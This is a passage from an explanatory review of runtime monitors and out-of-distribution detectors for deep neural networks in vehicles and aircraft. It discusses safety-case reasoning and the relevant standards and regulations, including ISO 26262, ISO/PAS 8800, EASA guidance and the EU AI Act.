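Hodge and colleagues accept several of these points. They criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a level of safety, since a detector that is right 99% of the time can still fail often enough to cause serious hazards. They also note that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe. Most research examines how unfamiliar data affect the DNN but not how those effects spread through the whole system. Very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

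The review distinguishes detectors that are part of the DNN from separate ones wrapped around it. The first kind needs less computation, but its performance is closely tied to the DNN's. The second kind is more useful in a safety case that relies on the detector being independent of the DNN, although a separate detector trained on the same images can still fail on the same inputs.

The objection is strongest when developers make claims about the monitor alone, and weaker when they test the DNN and the monitor together. If the two let through one error in 30,000 independent outputs, that result is equally good evidence whether or not anyone can explain the monitor's decisions, but only for the conditions tested. In a sensible safety case, developers would therefore credit a learned monitor with the reduction in errors measured in those conditions, and use simple checks on position, light and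 sensor faults to keep the system within them. Those checks must be adequate, and the results from the runway experiment show that this cannot be assumed.

### What standards and laws require

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake, and was not written with DNNs in mind. Henriksson reports that roughly two thirds of the standard's software risk-reduction techniques for the most dangerous hazards either do not apply to machine learning or need to be adapted. Most DNN errors fit better under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's abilities are insufficient.

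ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adds guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, testing, the assurance argument and measures during operation, including field monitoring. It does not prescribe a particular monitor or one error rate for every DNN. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and is not itself a law.

EASA's guidance for aviation is more specific about runtime monitoring. Under the 2024 version, which predates the June 2026 revision, applicants should design systems that check whether inputs stay within the ODD and outputs stay within the specified performance limits. Under the guidance, a system that explains an output to its users should also indicate how reliable that output is. A calibrated confidence level would be one way to do this.

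DIN SPEC 92005, published in 2024, covers methods for measuring uncertainty in machine learning, so it is the closest of these documents to the subject of confidence levels. It sets out terms, recommendations and requirements for developing and using these methods. It is voluntary, and drafting it required less consensus than drafting a full German standard.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to log events automatically. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and monitor their systems after sale. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make systems robust, but it does not require a confidence level for each output.

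According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Even then, most of the duties will not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains. The Act leaves these vehicles to the EU's transport laws, and the European Commission must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when adopting detailed rules under those laws.
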